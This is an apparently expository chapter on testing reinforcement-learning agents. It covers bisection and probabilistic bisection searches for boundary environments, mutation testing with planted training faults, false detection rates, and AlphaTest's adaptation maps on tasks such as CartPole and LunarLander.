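The grid's extra evaluations do provide more information, however. They show the reward across the whole space, including any isolated regions of poor performance, whereas bisection relies on assumptions about the values it skips. A coarse grid is a fairer comparison. With as many evaluations as the smallest search above, a tester could run a 6 × 6 grid, which would locate the boundary only roughly but might reveal more than one.

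### Smooth changes and single crossings

Tambon and colleagues support their assumption of continuity, or smooth change, by pointing out that Biagiola and Tonella used a similar search. Bisection can locate a sudden jump just as well as a gradual decline, but continuity affects what the tester finds there. Suppose a robot 60 cm wide has to drive through a doorway, and the parameter is the doorway's width. At 61 cm every competent agent gets through, while at 59 cm none can. The search will find the jump, but there is no environment of intermediate difficulty for it to find.

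Bisection depends more heavily on a *single crossing*, which means that in each direction, rewards stay unshifted up to one value and are shifted from there on. For example, a CartPole track could shake at a frequency between 1 and 10 but upset the pole only between 4 and 5, where the shaking matches the rhythm of the agent's own corrections. The algorithm would test 10, find no shift and keep 10 as its test environment, without ever trying a frequency between 4 and 5.

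A second pattern could arise in LunarLander. Slightly weaker gravity might raise the average score, which also counts as a shift, while much weaker gravity might leave the craft drifting and lower the score. Somewhere between the two, the average would pass through its E0 value again. There would then be three crossings, and bisection would find one without any sign that the others exist.

*Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured how well CartPole agents trained for one setting performed in others. Performance fell steadily as the difference in cart mass grew, which is the pattern bisection needs. Changes in the pole's mass gave more varied results. On Pendulum, in which an agent swings up a rod, Benjamins and colleagues found that the shape of the performance curve depended on which parameter they changed. Widening the range of starting angles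 or starting speeds had almost no effect, so a boundary search would return the search limit. Changes to gravity, the length of the rod, its maximum speed or the simulation's time step reduced performance much more.

A parameter can also have a threshold beyond which agents start to differ. In another pendulum task, *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) compared three training methods at a range of masses and lengths. The methods performed similarly at every length and at masses up to about 1.6, above which the simplest method performed best. This comparison is between training methods rather than between E and E0, but it supports the idea that searching along a well-chosen parameter can find environments that separate agents.

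These results concern average performance on a few small tasks, and none of them shows that there is only one crossing in general. A search can guard against missing other crossings by testing a few evenly spaced values before bisecting. In the example, five extra values would take only 1,000 more episodes and would reveal any band wide enough to contain one of them.

### When a comparison is wrong

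The worked example assumed that every test gave the right answer. Suppose instead that the test at 5.5 misses the shift. The remaining range becomes 5.5 to 10, which excludes the boundary at 5. Every later midpoint then shows a shift, and the search returns 5.5. If the test at 3.25 gives a false alarm instead, the range becomes 1 to 3.25, all later midpoints are unshifted, and the search returns 3.18. Bisection never revisits a half it has discarded, so later correct answers can't repair the mistake.

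After such an error, one end of the range stops moving. If all the answers were correct and the boundary were equally likely to be anywhere, the last five answers would all point towards the same end in only about one search in 16, so it is sensible to retest that end when they do.

Errors are likely even with groups of 20 agents. At that size, average reward must change by about 0.64 standard deviations for the difference to be significant. Suppose that average reward falls linearly and has dropped by this amount when the parameter reaches 5. The test then detects a shift at 5 about half the time, which is a reasonable definition of the boundary. It almost always detects the shift at 10, but at 5.5 it misses the shift in about 40% of searches with freshly trained agents. It raises a false alarm in about 19% of searches at 3.25 and 38% at 4.375. These figures assume that an agent's scores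 in the two environments are uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce them to about 36%, 11% and 33%. In either case, the test is much too imprecise to locate the boundary to within 0.1.

Buyukkalayci, Karakas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Binary Search via Overlapping Partitions*, give the chance of losing the target over a whole search. If step *t* goes wrong with probability P_t when all earlier steps were right, then over β steps

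$$P_{\text{error}} = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{\beta}(1-P_t)$$

A seven-step search with a 5% chance of error at each step would fail about 30% of the time. One remedy, developed for locating a signal source with noisy sensors, is to let the two halves of the range overlap. With an overlap of a tenth of the range on each side of the midpoint, a test at 5.5 would lead to either 1 to 6.4 or 4.6 to 10. A boundary at 5 lies in both, so the search keeps it even if the test result is wrong. Each step keeps 60% of the range instead of 50%, which raises the number of steps in the example from seven to nine. Each further increase in overlap reduces errors by less.

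### Probabilistic bisection

*Probabilistic bisection* discards nothing. The tester starts with a probability distribution for the boundary's position, usually uniform between E0 and the limit, and tests the median, the value with half the probability on each side. If an answer is correct with probability *p*, the update for every possible position *x* is

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = \begin{cases} 2p\,f(x) & \text{on the side indicated by the answer} \\ 2(1-p)\,f(x) & \text{on the other side} \end{cases}$$

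The total probability remains 1 because each side held half of it before the update. The tester then repeats the process at the new median. With *p* = 1, this is ordinary bisection.

Waeber, Frazier and Henderson, in *Probabilistic Bisection Search for Stochastic Root Finding*, show a search that begins at 0.5, 0.385, 0.296 and 0.364 on a scale from 0 to 1. These numbers correspond to *p* = 0.65. On the scale from 1 to 10 in the earlier example, with the boundary at 5, the search would go as follows:

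| Value tested | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.50 | shift | yes |
| 4.46 | shift | no |
| 3.66 | no shift | yes |
| 4.28 | no shift | yes |

The next median is 5.00. Two correct answers brought the search back past the mistake at 4.46, whereas ordinary bisection could never have returned above that value. *Probabilistic Bisection Algorithm Provably Achieves Exponential Convergence* proves that the tested values oscillate around the true position and close in on it at a geometric rate, as in ordinary bisection without noise.

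That speed depends on a constant error rate. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2025) also works with this model, in which every reply is wrong with the same fixed probability below one half. A shift test behaves differently because its answers become less reliable as the search approaches the boundary. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, address this by repeating the test at each value until one answer is far enough ahead. They count +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, and stop after *m* repetitions if the total is at least

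$$k_m = \sqrt{2m\left(\ln(m+1) - \ln\gamma\right)}$$

in either direction. The resulting decision is wrong with a probability of at most γ/2. For a limit of 5%, γ is 0.1, and even unanimous answers must reach ten before the rule allows a decision. At 200 episodes each, this makes 2,000 for one midpoint, more than the entire search in the first example. Close to the boundary the number grows without limit. Over the whole search, the error shrinks slightly more slowly than one over the square root of the number of tests, so halving it takes about four times as many.

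*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) uses a model that fits a shift test better. It assumes only that the probability of a positive answer rises along the line, and the search looks for a position where that probability is close to a target, which for a shift test could be a 50% chance of detection. Gretta and Price compare this to finding the dose of a poison that kills half of a population, where doses close to the true one are the hardest to tell apart. Their method starts with probabilistic bisection, then searches among the positions the bisection visited. It needed fewer tests than ordinary bisection with repetition when there were at least 1,000 possible positions, and 2.3 times fewer with a billion. The example here has only 90 positions at a precision of 0.1, so ordinary bisection with repetition is probably good enough.

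Repetition still requires many tests. A formula from Gretta and Price gives about 1,100 tests for 90 positions if the tester wants a value where the chance of detection is between 40% and 60% and accepts a 5% risk of failure. Most testers would do better to accept a wider boundary.

All of these methods also require each repetition to provide new information. Tambon and colleagues fix the random seed of their evaluation so that every agent faces the same ten episodes. If the policies choose their actions without randomness, repeating a test would produce the same scores and the same mistake. New episodes remove one source of error, but the 20 agents stay the same. If those agents are unusually sensitive to a heavy pole, more episodes will only give a more precise estimate of the boundary for those agents. Finding the boundary for the training recipe requires training new agents.

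A significance test requires strong evidence before it reports a shift, so its boundary moves as the tester adds agents. The tester could instead choose a margin in points and define *h*(*x*) as the average loss at *x* minus the margin. The boundary is then the *root* of *h*, the point where it equals zero, and adding agents makes the answer at each *x* more reliable without moving the boundary. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) treats finding such a root as learning the edge of the region where a function is positive. Like *Probabilistic Bisection with Spatial Metamodels* (2018), it uses only the sign of each noisy measurement.

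### The effect of the search limits

The tester's choice of limits affects the result even when every comparison is correct. In the first example, an upper limit of 4 would give a result of 4 because the search found no shift there. The list of test environments doesn't distinguish this from a real boundary, so the tester should record it separately. An upper limit of 100 would still give a value near 5 and require only three more midpoints than a limit of 10. Generous limits therefore add little work if there is a single crossing.

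When there are several crossings, the limit can determine which one the search finds. Suppose rewards shift between 3 and 4.5, return to normal, and shift again above 7. With a limit of 10, the first midpoint is 5.5, which is unshifted, so the search converges on 7. With a limit of 14, the first two midpoints are 7.5 and 4.25, which are both shifted, so the search converges on 3. Widening the limit moves the reported boundary closer to E0, even though the agents and the simulation are the same.

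In the published experiments, the parameter ranges affected how many environments the search produced. For CartPole, Tambon and colleagues let the cart's mass range from 1 to 20 and the pole's from 0.1 to 20. Both lower limits equal the defaults, so the search could only increase the masses, which is why it produced just four environments: one with a heavier cart, one with a heavier pole, one with both, and E0 itself. In LunarLander, gravity could range from −20 to 0 and side engine power from 0 to 5, with defaults of −10 and 0.6. The search could therefore raise or lower either parameter, and with the reward test it produced eight or nine environments.

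The search allows a pole mass of up to 200 times the default, whereas the CARL library allows only ten times. If healthy agents coped with every pole up to CARL's limit of 1, a search within CARL's bounds would return 1 without finding a boundary. The wider search could continue to a pole several times heavier than the cart.

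## Do boundary environments expose faulty agents?

A boundary environment is useful to a tester if faulty agents (mutants) behave differently from healthy agents in it. Tambon and colleagues checked this on CartPole and LunarLander with three training algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN. In each of the six settings, they trained 20 healthy agents and 20 mutants with each fault. A search with the healthy agents produced between four and nine environments per setting, always including E0. They ran every mutant in all of its setting's environments and used a statistical test to compare each group of 20 mutants with the healthy agents in the same environment.

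### The faults

Four of the faults corrupt the data that reaches the agent. One adds noise to the reward, and another repeats the previous observation. A third returns a next state and reward that match each other but are unrelated to the agent's action. The fourth returns a next state and reward that are unrelated both to the action and to each other. These faults occur at every training step. Tambon and colleagues accept that this may be unrealistic for a faulty sensor, but at a lower rate, chance would have determined which steps were affected.

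Five more faults are programming mistakes: leaving out the discount factor, adding up rewards in the wrong order, never updating the agent's observation, failing to record the end of an episode (a "missing terminal state") and using the wrong loss function. The last three replace the neural network's activation function with ReLU, replace it with a sigmoid, or replace the optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Two of the twelve faults do not apply to DQN, which already uses ReLU and does not add up rewards in that way. This leaves 68 combinations of fault and setting.

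In 2023 the team found that its DQN version of the missing-discount-factor fault also mishandled the ends of episodes. Retrained mutants still failed both statistical tests in E0, but the published DQN counts for this fault in the changed environments come from the earlier version.

### Faults that appear only in changed environments

Under the reward test, every environment, including E0, exposed six of the faults wherever they applied: the wrong loss function, the wrongly ordered rewards, the frozen observation, SGD, and the two faults that return unrelated states or rewards. These faults do so much damage that any test would detect them. The table shows how many environments exposed each of the other six, with the cases that the reward test missed in E0 in bold.

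| Fault | CartPole PPO | CartPole A2C | CartPole DQN | LunarLander PPO | LunarLander A2C | LunarLander DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated observation | **0/4** | **0/4** | 4/4 | **0/8** | **0/9** | 8/9 |
| Reward noise | **3/4** | 4/4 | **0/4** | **1/8** | **0/9** | **0/9** |
| No discount factor | 4/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 8/8 | **6/9** | 9/9 |
| Missing terminal state | **3/4** | **3/4** | 4/4 | **0/8** | **2/9** | **0/9** |
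| ReLU activation | **3/4** | 4/4 | n/a | **4/8** | 3/9 | n/a |
| Sigmoid activation | 4/4 | 2/4 | 4/4 | 8/8 | **5/9** | **0/9** |

The first column shows the clearest successes. Reward noise, a missing terminal state and the ReLU activation all escaped detection in E0, but the other three environments (a heavier cart, a heavier pole and both together) each exposed all three faults. This is probably because CartPole has a maximum score, which slightly worse agents can also reach in E0. With heavier masses, healthy agents still do about as well, but slightly worse agents fall behind.

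Across all six settings, the reward test missed 19 of the 68 combinations in E0, and the changed environments caught nine of those. That sounds like a strong result for boundary environments, but any extra tests would have caught something. A better comparison is between E0 and a single changed environment. Removing E0 from the published counts gives the following averages:

| Setting | Faults tested | Caught in E0 | Caught per changed environment, on average | Caught at least once |
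|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole PPO | 12 | 8 | 11.0 | 11 |
| CartPole A2C | 12 | 10 | 10.0 | 11 |
| CartPole DQN | 10 | 9 | 9.0 | 9 |
| LunarLander PPO | 12 | 8 | 8.7 | 10 |
| LunarLander A2C | 12 | 7 | 7.9 | 10 |
| LunarLander DQN | 10 | 7 | 6.9 | 7 |

Only CartPole with PPO shows a large gain. Elsewhere, a typical changed environment exposes about as many faults as E0, and most of the benefit comes from different environments exposing different faults. Some changed environments miss faults that E0 exposes. For example, on LunarLander with A2C, E0 exposed the ReLU activation fault, but only two of the eight changed environments did.

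The distance test, which compares whole distributions of rewards, detected 57 of the 68 combinations in E0 and all 68 in at least one environment. However, a test that flags every mutant might also flag healthy agents, and this test's p-values are unreliable. Its results were also inconsistent for the PPO mutants with reward noise on CartPole. It did not detect them in E0, but the later count lists them as exposed in all four environments, including E0. The test samples at random, so a borderline result can change when a tester repeats it.

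### Faults that no environment caught

Ten combinations survived the reward test everywhere. Three involve DQN on LunarLander, where reward noise, a missing terminal state and the sigmoid activation each scored 0 out of 9. These faults probably did some harm. When Tambon and colleagues paired healthy agents with mutants in E0, the mutant's reward fell below 90% of the healthy agent's in 60%, 70% and 80% of the pairs respectively. The sigmoid mutant therefore met the ratio rule's requirement for a kill, even though it survived the reward test.

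The likely explanation is that the healthy DQN agents' scores vary so much that the reward test needs a difference of about 54 points. They may vary this much because the agents trained for only 100,000 steps, compared with two million for PPO and A2C. Moving to a boundary environment can't help much if the healthy agents' scores vary as much there. Training better healthy agents would probably improve detection more than a better search would.

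A surviving mutant may also be harmless. With PPO and A2C, no environment exposed the repeated-observation fault under the reward test, and in E0 at most 30% of the pairs fell below the ratio threshold. In *Software Testing of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Popoola (2024) repeated part of the experiment on a version of CartPole in which the agent can choose any force within a range. The study used ten agents per group, tested them only in the original environment, and never detected this fault with PPO, A2C or DDPG. Popoola suggests that these algorithms learn from many stored experiences, so a repeated observation has little effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because DQN also stores past experiences, yet all four CartPole environments and eight of the nine LunarLander environments exposed the fault in DQN agents.

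Faults that corrupt data passing between the simulator and the training program are easier to find by checking the data directly than by changing the environment. Gou and Lu recorded each step twice, once beside the simulator and once beside the training program, and compared the two records. The comparison caught all 585 runs in which they had corrupted the data, including runs with repeated observations. On Pendulum, it added a median of 3% to the training time. It can't reveal a wrong loss function or activation, since neither changes the data in transit. Changed environments are more useful for faults inside the learning program, where there may be no second record to compare.

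### An activation fault and weak gravity

A set of environments can also show which settings expose a fault. With PPO on LunarLander, the ReLU fault went undetected in E0 but was detected in four of the eight environments. Tambon and colleagues plotted the eight by gravity and side engine power. The environments with weaker gravity than E0 exposed the fault, while those with stronger gravity did not. Near normal gravity, the fault showed up only when the side engine was more powerful. Of two environments with similar settings, one exposed the fault and the other did not, which suggests that a boundary for detecting this fault lies between them.

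A tester could use such a map to diagnose an agent. If an agent of unknown quality did badly only in weak gravity, the tester could check its activation function, among other things. But eight points are too few to establish the pattern. There are 256 ways to divide eight environments into "caught" and "missed", and a straight line can produce up to 58 of them. If the verdicts were random, a straight line would therefore separate them up to 23% of the time. Tambon and colleagues also chose this case from many as an illustration, and they did not test why weaker gravity should matter.

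The search used only healthy agents, so the ReLU mutants might begin to perform worse than healthy ones somewhere between E0 and the boundary. Tambon and colleagues point out that environments in that range could also expose the fault. Finding where detection begins would require another search that includes the mutants.

### Combined faults

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that real faults often combine problems in the data, the network and the training settings, while most tools plant one problem at a time. It is unclear whether the resulting mutants behave like real faults, and this uncertainty applies to every result above.

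Tambon and colleagues also trained agents with two faults. They used only faults that some environments caught and others missed, which gave 12 pairs under the reward test and 23 under the distance test. Let T_A and T_B be the sets of environments that expose faults A and B separately, and T_AB the set that exposes agents with both. They call the pair *subsuming* if

$$|T_{AB}| < |T_A \cup T_B|$$

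which means that fewer environments expose the pair than expose at least one of its parts. Such pairs interest testers because they might represent subtler faults. The pair is *strongly* subsuming if T_AB also lies entirely within the overlap of T_A and T_B, so that any environment exposing the pair also exposes each fault separately.

| Decision rule | Pairs | Not subsuming | Weakly subsuming | Strongly subsuming |
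|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward test | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Distance test | 23 | 7 | 16 | 0 |

Tambon and colleagues conclude that most combined faults are subsuming and therefore harder to detect, but under the reward test exactly half are subsuming. More importantly, the definition favours their conclusion, because two separate faults have two chances of detection in each environment, while the pair has only one. Suppose that each of eight environments independently has a 50% chance of exposing each of fault A, fault B and the pair. The pair is then exactly as easy to detect as either fault, but it will count as subsuming about 79% of the time. The observed shares of 50% and 70% are lower, so they give little reason to think that combining faults makes them harder to detect.

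The two strongly subsuming pairs are harder to dismiss. Both come from CartPole with PPO, where all three changed environments exposed every component fault. At most two of those environments exposed each pair, so adding a second fault made detection less likely. The faults in each pair might partly cancel out. But the pairs needed newly trained agents, and a small difference between groups could also have pushed one verdict below the threshold.

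### Can these mutants measure the quality of a test?

A set of mutants can show which of two test methods is better only if the better method kills more of them. The evaluation of μPRL (2024), a later mutation tool, measures how much the share of killed mutants depends on whether a weak or a strong generator supplied the test scenarios, a quantity called *sensitivity*. μPRL's mutants were substantially more sensitive than those from RLMutation, Tambon and colleagues' tool, and μPRL's new fault types account for much of the difference.

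The kill counts above support this too. The reward test killed 45 of the 68 combinations in every environment and ten in none, so the choice of environment mattered for only 13. A team that used these mutants to compare boundary environments with another method could easily get a tie, even if one method were much better at finding subtle faults.

μPRL's result does not mean that boundary environments are weak tests, because its scenarios vary the starting conditions and leave the physics alone. A mutant that fails from every starting position, or from none, might still differ from healthy agents under a heavier pole, as happened on CartPole. RLMutation's lower sensitivity is a reason to use subtler faults in the next experiment.

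### Boundary environments against random ones

Tambon and colleagues prefer boundary environments to random ones only as a heuristic, and they report no random baseline. Later work on their method doesn't settle whether boundary environments are better at exposing faulty agents. Popoola tested agents only in the original environment, and Gou and Lu ran their final policies only in clean copies of it. No published experiment appears to compare boundary and random environments using the same amount of testing.

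Research on image classifiers gives the idea some support. *DeepMutation* (2018) argues that inputs near a classifier's decision boundary are more likely to kill mutants, because a small change in the network can move the boundary past them and change their label. The reward boundary, by contrast, marks where healthy agents begin to lose points, and a fault doesn't necessarily change how agents behave there.

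A fault would show up at the boundary if it made agents less tolerant of change. Suppose healthy agents keep their full score up to a pole mass of 0.5, and mutants only up to 0.3. Below 0.3 the two groups score the same. From 0.3 to 0.5 the gap grows because only the mutants' scores fall. For a fault like this, the boundary is a better test than any environment closer to E0. It may not be better than an environment slightly farther out, because if both groups' scores fall at the same rate beyond 0.5, the gap stays the same until the mutants reach the lowest possible score. If a fault lowers scores by the same amount everywhere, all environments, including E0, are equally good tests.

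The case for boundary environments depends on where random environments would fall. If the search limits are wide, most random environments might lie so far out that healthy agents and mutants both fail, and boundary environments would distinguish them much better. Random environments might do just as well if the limits are narrow and surround the region where healthy agents start to struggle. A comparison would have to report results for several sets of limits.

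The comparison should also count the episodes used by the search. With 12 faults, running one environment takes 2,400 episodes for the mutants and 200 for the healthy agents. The two-parameter search in the earlier example used between 7,400 and 12,200 episodes before any mutant ran, enough to run about three to five more environments. Nine environments from a search should therefore be compared with 12 to 14 random ones. The team has published its trained agents, so a first comparison would need only simulation.

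Choosing the hardest tests would not solve the problem either, because a test that nearly every healthy agent fails leaves little room for a faulty one to do worse. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) runs a set of strong policies on each candidate test, which fixes the starting state and all later randomness. A test's difficulty is the fraction of policies that fail it, or zero if they all fail, so with 20 policies the highest possible score is 19/20. The method keeps the hardest tests for different kinds of behaviour, and these reveal more weaknesses than tests chosen with a single policy. Such tests may help find weaknesses that many policies share, but mutation testing needs environments that are easy enough for healthy agents and too hard for faulty ones.

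### False detections

Each additional environment gives a test another opportunity to flag a mutant by chance. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens with the same thresholds for the p-value and Cohen's d. They trained 200 healthy networks to read handwritten digits, split them in half and repeatedly compared 20 from one half with 20 from the other. The test declared one healthy group a mutant in 6% of comparisons.

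If the same rate applied to agents, and the environments were independent, a harmless fault would have a 39% chance of at least one kill in eight environments and a 43% chance in nine. The true figures are probably lower because the same agents run in every environment, which makes the verdicts similar. Even so, one kill out of eight for reward noise on LunarLander with PPO is weak evidence that the environment exposed the fault. The three CartPole faults killed in all three changed environments are more convincing, but those nine kills are not independent because they all rely on the same 20 healthy agents and the same ten episodes. One unusually good healthy group could account for several of them.

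The search makes it more likely that the healthy agents scored well by luck. It keeps an environment if the 20 healthy agents show no significant drop there, which can happen by chance even when the true drop is large. Any mutants will then look worse by comparison. Suppose the true drop is one standard deviation, the spread is the same in both environments and the scores are uncorrelated. The search would accept that environment about 13% of the time. In those cases, a new group of healthy agents would score significantly below the original group about 9% of the time, compared with the usual 2.5%.

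Popoola's experiment may include a false detection. One mutant switched the optimiser to Adam, and the reward test killed it once. Popoola describes Adam as the default for all three algorithms, in which case the switch should have changed nothing. For PPO or DDPG, the kill would be a false alarm. However, the library's version of A2C uses RMSprop by default, so for A2C the switch would be a real change.

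*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a study of statistical tests in reinforcement learning, found that real false-alarm rates can exceed the nominal 5% and recommends measuring them directly. For boundary environments, this would mean training a second group of 20 healthy agents in each setting, running them as if they were mutants and counting the kills. The experiment here needed 1,360 agents with single faults, so 120 more would have added only about 9%. New episodes and a new healthy baseline would also remove the advantage the search gives the original group. Tambon and colleagues report no such control.

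A verdict of "killed" or "not killed" also hides how close the result was. In the digit experiment, removing about 9% of the training data led to a kill in 45% of comparisons, and removing about 12% led to one in 47%, so the two faults were almost equally detectable. Yet on the networks supplied with DeepCrime, which uses the same test, the smaller removal counted as killed and the larger one did not.

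The remedy that Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol propose is to estimate the probability of a kill. They draw 20 healthy and 20 faulty networks at random, apply the test, and repeat this 100 times. If *k* comparisons end in a kill, the estimate for the probability π is

$$\pi \sim \text{Beta}(k+1,\; 101-k)$$

a distribution that peaks at *k*/100. They then repeat the whole procedure on resampled sets of networks, because 100 draws from one limited set would make the result look too certain. A fault can come out as likely killed, likely not killed or undecided. They trained 200 networks for each fault, ten times as many as in the reinforcement-learning experiment. With 20 agents per group, there is nothing left to resample unless each comparison uses fewer of them. A tester with limited computing time could start with the second healthy group and save the larger sets of agents for faults that only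 one or two environments catch.

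## What happens to the boundary if the agent may keep learning?

The agents in the previous experiments had finished training, so they could not improve in a changed environment. Some systems keep learning while in use, and their testers also need to know which losses of reward more training would repair. Biagiola and Tonella's tool AlphaTest continues an agent's training in a series of changed environments and maps where the agent recovers. Researchers call an agent's ability to keep learning *plasticity*.

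### Adaptation and regression

AlphaTest takes one agent trained in E0 and trains it further in a changed environment E, for up to half as long as the original training took. The agent *adapts* if its average reward in E comes within 20% of the original level. In the paper's running example, CartPole counts as solved at 475 points, so an agent must average at least 380. AlphaTest checks the average at regular intervals and stops training as soon as the agent reaches the threshold.

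AlphaTest repeats the extra training with different seeds, three times in the main experiments. An agent that learns to balance a heavier pole may also forget how to balance the original one, which is a *regression*. AlphaTest therefore puts every agent that adapted back into E0 and checks whether its reward there has fallen by more than 5%. These checks give two probabilities:

$$P_A = \frac{\text{runs that adapt to } E}{\text{all runs}}, \qquad P_R = \frac{\text{adapted agents that regress in } E_0}{\text{runs that adapt to } E}$$

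The verdict is "adapted" if the *adaptation probability* P_A is above 0.5, which requires at least two of the three runs to adapt. The verdict is "regressed" if P_R is above 0.5. If two runs adapt and one of those two agents regresses, P_R is exactly 0.5, so the verdict is not "regressed".

For each algorithm, all three runs start from the best agent that Biagiola and Tonella obtained. The seeds therefore show how much the extra training varies, but not whether another agent trained the same way would adapt equally well.

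The boundary now lies between environments to which the agent can adapt and those to which it can't. AlphaTest describes it with *boundary pairs*, which are two environments close together with opposite verdicts. If the environments have parameter values p₁, …, pₙ and q₁, …, qₙ, the distance between them is the average relative difference:

$$\text{dist}(p, q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|p_i - q_i|}{(|p_i| + |q_i|)/2}$$

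The two environments form a boundary pair if this distance is no more than a chosen limit ε.

### A worked example on CartPole

Biagiola and Tonella explain the search with an example in which the parameters are cart mass, from 1 to 10, and pole mass, from 0.1 to 4. E0 is (1.0, 0.1). The numbers are invented for illustration.

AlphaTest first sets its step sizes. It doubles one parameter at a time, or halves it if smaller values make the task harder, until the agent fails the 20% condition without any further training. If the agent fails when the cart's mass reaches 2.0 or the pole's mass reaches 0.4, the *multipliers* are 2 and 4. This stage uses the frozen agent because running it takes much less compute than training it.

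AlphaTest then runs an *exponential search*. It repeatedly multiplies the cart mass and the pole mass, up to limits of 10 and 4. This gives cart masses of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 and pole masses of 0.1, 0.4, 1.6 and 4, which combine into 19 environments besides E0. AlphaTest picks from these at random and trains the agent in each until it finds one where the agent fails. In the example, the agent adapts to (4.0, 1.6) in all three runs but to (10.0, 4.0) in none.

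A *binary search* then narrows the gap between E0 and the failure. At each step, AlphaTest picks one parameter at random and sets it halfway between its values in the two environments. The last column of the table shows the distance between the current success and the current failure.

| Environment | Runs that adapt | Verdict | Current success | Current failure | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
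| (10.0, 4.0) | 0 of 3 | fails | (1.0, 0.1) | (10.0, 4.0) | 1.77 |
| (5.5, 4.0) | 1 of 3 | fails | (1.0, 0.1) | (5.5, 4.0) | 1.64 |
| (5.5, 2.05) | 2 of 3 | adapts | (5.5, 2.05) | (5.5, 4.0) | 0.32 |

The last two distances are

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4.5}{3.25} + \frac{3.9}{2.05}\right) = 1.64, \qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(0 + \frac{1.95}{3.025}\right) = 0.32$$

The example sets ε to 0.5, so the search stops at 0.32 and returns (5.5, 2.05) and (5.5, 4.0) as a boundary pair. AlphaTest then goes back to the list of 19 environments and repeats both searches until it has a verdict on each.

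A limit of 0.5 is generous, since one pole in this pair is almost twice as heavy as the other. Biagiola and Tonella suggest 0.05 for a small change. If two environments differ in only one of two parameters, that limit lets its values be about 10% apart. With four parameters, it allows about 22%, because the formula also averages over the three unchanged ones. The formula also works badly for a parameter with a default of 0, such as CartPole's friction. Any positive friction, however small, has a relative difference of 2 from zero friction, so with two parameters the distance is at least 1.

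Three runs are also very few for deciding which side of the boundary an environment is on. The two environments in this pair got different verdicts because of a single run. If the agent had a 50% chance of adapting to each environment, this pattern would still appear a quarter of the time.

### Filling in the map

To estimate how much change the agent can cope with, AlphaTest divides each parameter's range into 100 steps, which gives a grid of 10,000 cells for two parameters. It enters the adaptation probabilities found by the search, then repeatedly fills empty cells with the average of any neighbours that have values until the grid is full. The *adaptation volume* is the fraction of cells with P_A above 0.5. The *anti-regression volume* is the fraction of those cells where P_R is at most 0.5.

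The search interpolates most of the map. For PPO on CartPole, it trained the agent in an average of about 18 environments and inferred the rest of the 10,000 cells.

With three or more parameters, AlphaTest projects the boundary pairs onto a plane, groups them and fits a decision tree that separates the groups. For PPO on CartPole, the tree used the pole's mass and the friction but never the pole's length. The tree only describes how the groups differ, so a parameter it leaves out can still be important. Length, for example, was the more critical parameter in the two-parameter maps.

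### Skipping runs by dominance

AlphaTest avoids much of the training by assuming that a harder setting of one parameter stays harder whatever the other parameters are. One environment *dominates* another if it is at least as hard in every parameter and harder in at least one. If the agent failed in (5.5, 4.0), AlphaTest assumes it would also fail in (8.0, 4.0). If the agent adapted to (4.0, 1.6), AlphaTest assumes it would also adapt to (2.0, 0.4).

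In the experiments, this rule inferred the results for between 43% and 95% of the environments without training. Biagiola and Tonella estimate that training in all of those environments would have made the search about three and a half times as long on average. They report no check of the inferred results, which would have required training in at least a sample of the skipped environments.

The dominance rule fails when one change compensates for another. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that a very light and long pole is harder to balance in CartPole. AlphaTest's three-parameter version of CartPole treats both extra length and extra mass as harder. If the agent failed with a long, light pole, the rule would exclude every heavier pole of that length, including any the agent could balance.

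Dominance also spreads errors. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of adapting to an environment in each run. Three runs will give a verdict of failure 35% of the time, and AlphaTest will then apply that verdict to all harder environments. Five runs reduce that chance only to 32%.

The argument is even weaker for regressions, because AlphaTest copies P_R from the dominating environment along with P_A. An agent does not necessarily forget more in a hard environment than in an easy one. The map for DQN on CartPole shows an isolated region of regressions at low friction and pole lengths between about 1.2 and 1.76, while agents trained in some harder environments still performed well in E0.

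### Results on four small tasks

Biagiola and Tonella tested PPO, SAC and DQN on CartPole, Pendulum, MountainCar and Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a given height. They ran AlphaTest five times for each combination and compared it with a random search, which picks an environment and then tests two neighbours along each parameter to see whether any has the opposite verdict.

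AlphaTest found significantly more boundary pairs in 11 of the 12 comparisons with two parameters. For PPO on CartPole, for example, it found 5.6 pairs on average against 0.8, and for DQN on MountainCar, 50.4 against 8.0. The exception was DQN on CartPole, with 5.8 against 6.6. Its pairs were also significantly more spread out for PPO and SAC on CartPole and on Acrobot.

The comparison matched the two methods by the number of environments with a verdict, including those that AlphaTest skipped. For PPO on CartPole, the random search trained the agent in 55 environments and AlphaTest in about 18, so AlphaTest saved more computation than the comparison suggests. However, the random search was a weak baseline, because its 55 environments came from only 11 random picks, and a pick was useful only if it landed next to the boundary. A fairer test of the exponential search would pick environments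 at random until one failed and then bisect between it and E0.

The table gives the average adaptation volume for each task with two parameters, followed by the share of the adapted region without regressions.

| Task | Parameters | PPO | SAC | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | pole length, cart friction | 29%, 95% | 12%, 86% | 27%, 76% |
| Pendulum | time step, rod length | 3.0%, 80% | 5.0%, 85% | 1.4%, 88% |
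| MountainCar | engine force, gravity | 1.0%, 55% | 0.2%, 82% | 0.4%, 80% |
| Acrobot | length and centre of mass of first link | 1.0%, 100% | 0.9%, 93% | 0.9%, 100% |

PPO has the largest volume on three of the four tasks, but not all of these leads are meaningful. On CartPole, its volume varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, far more than its lead over DQN. In Biagiola and Tonella's maps for this task, DQN has the larger region.

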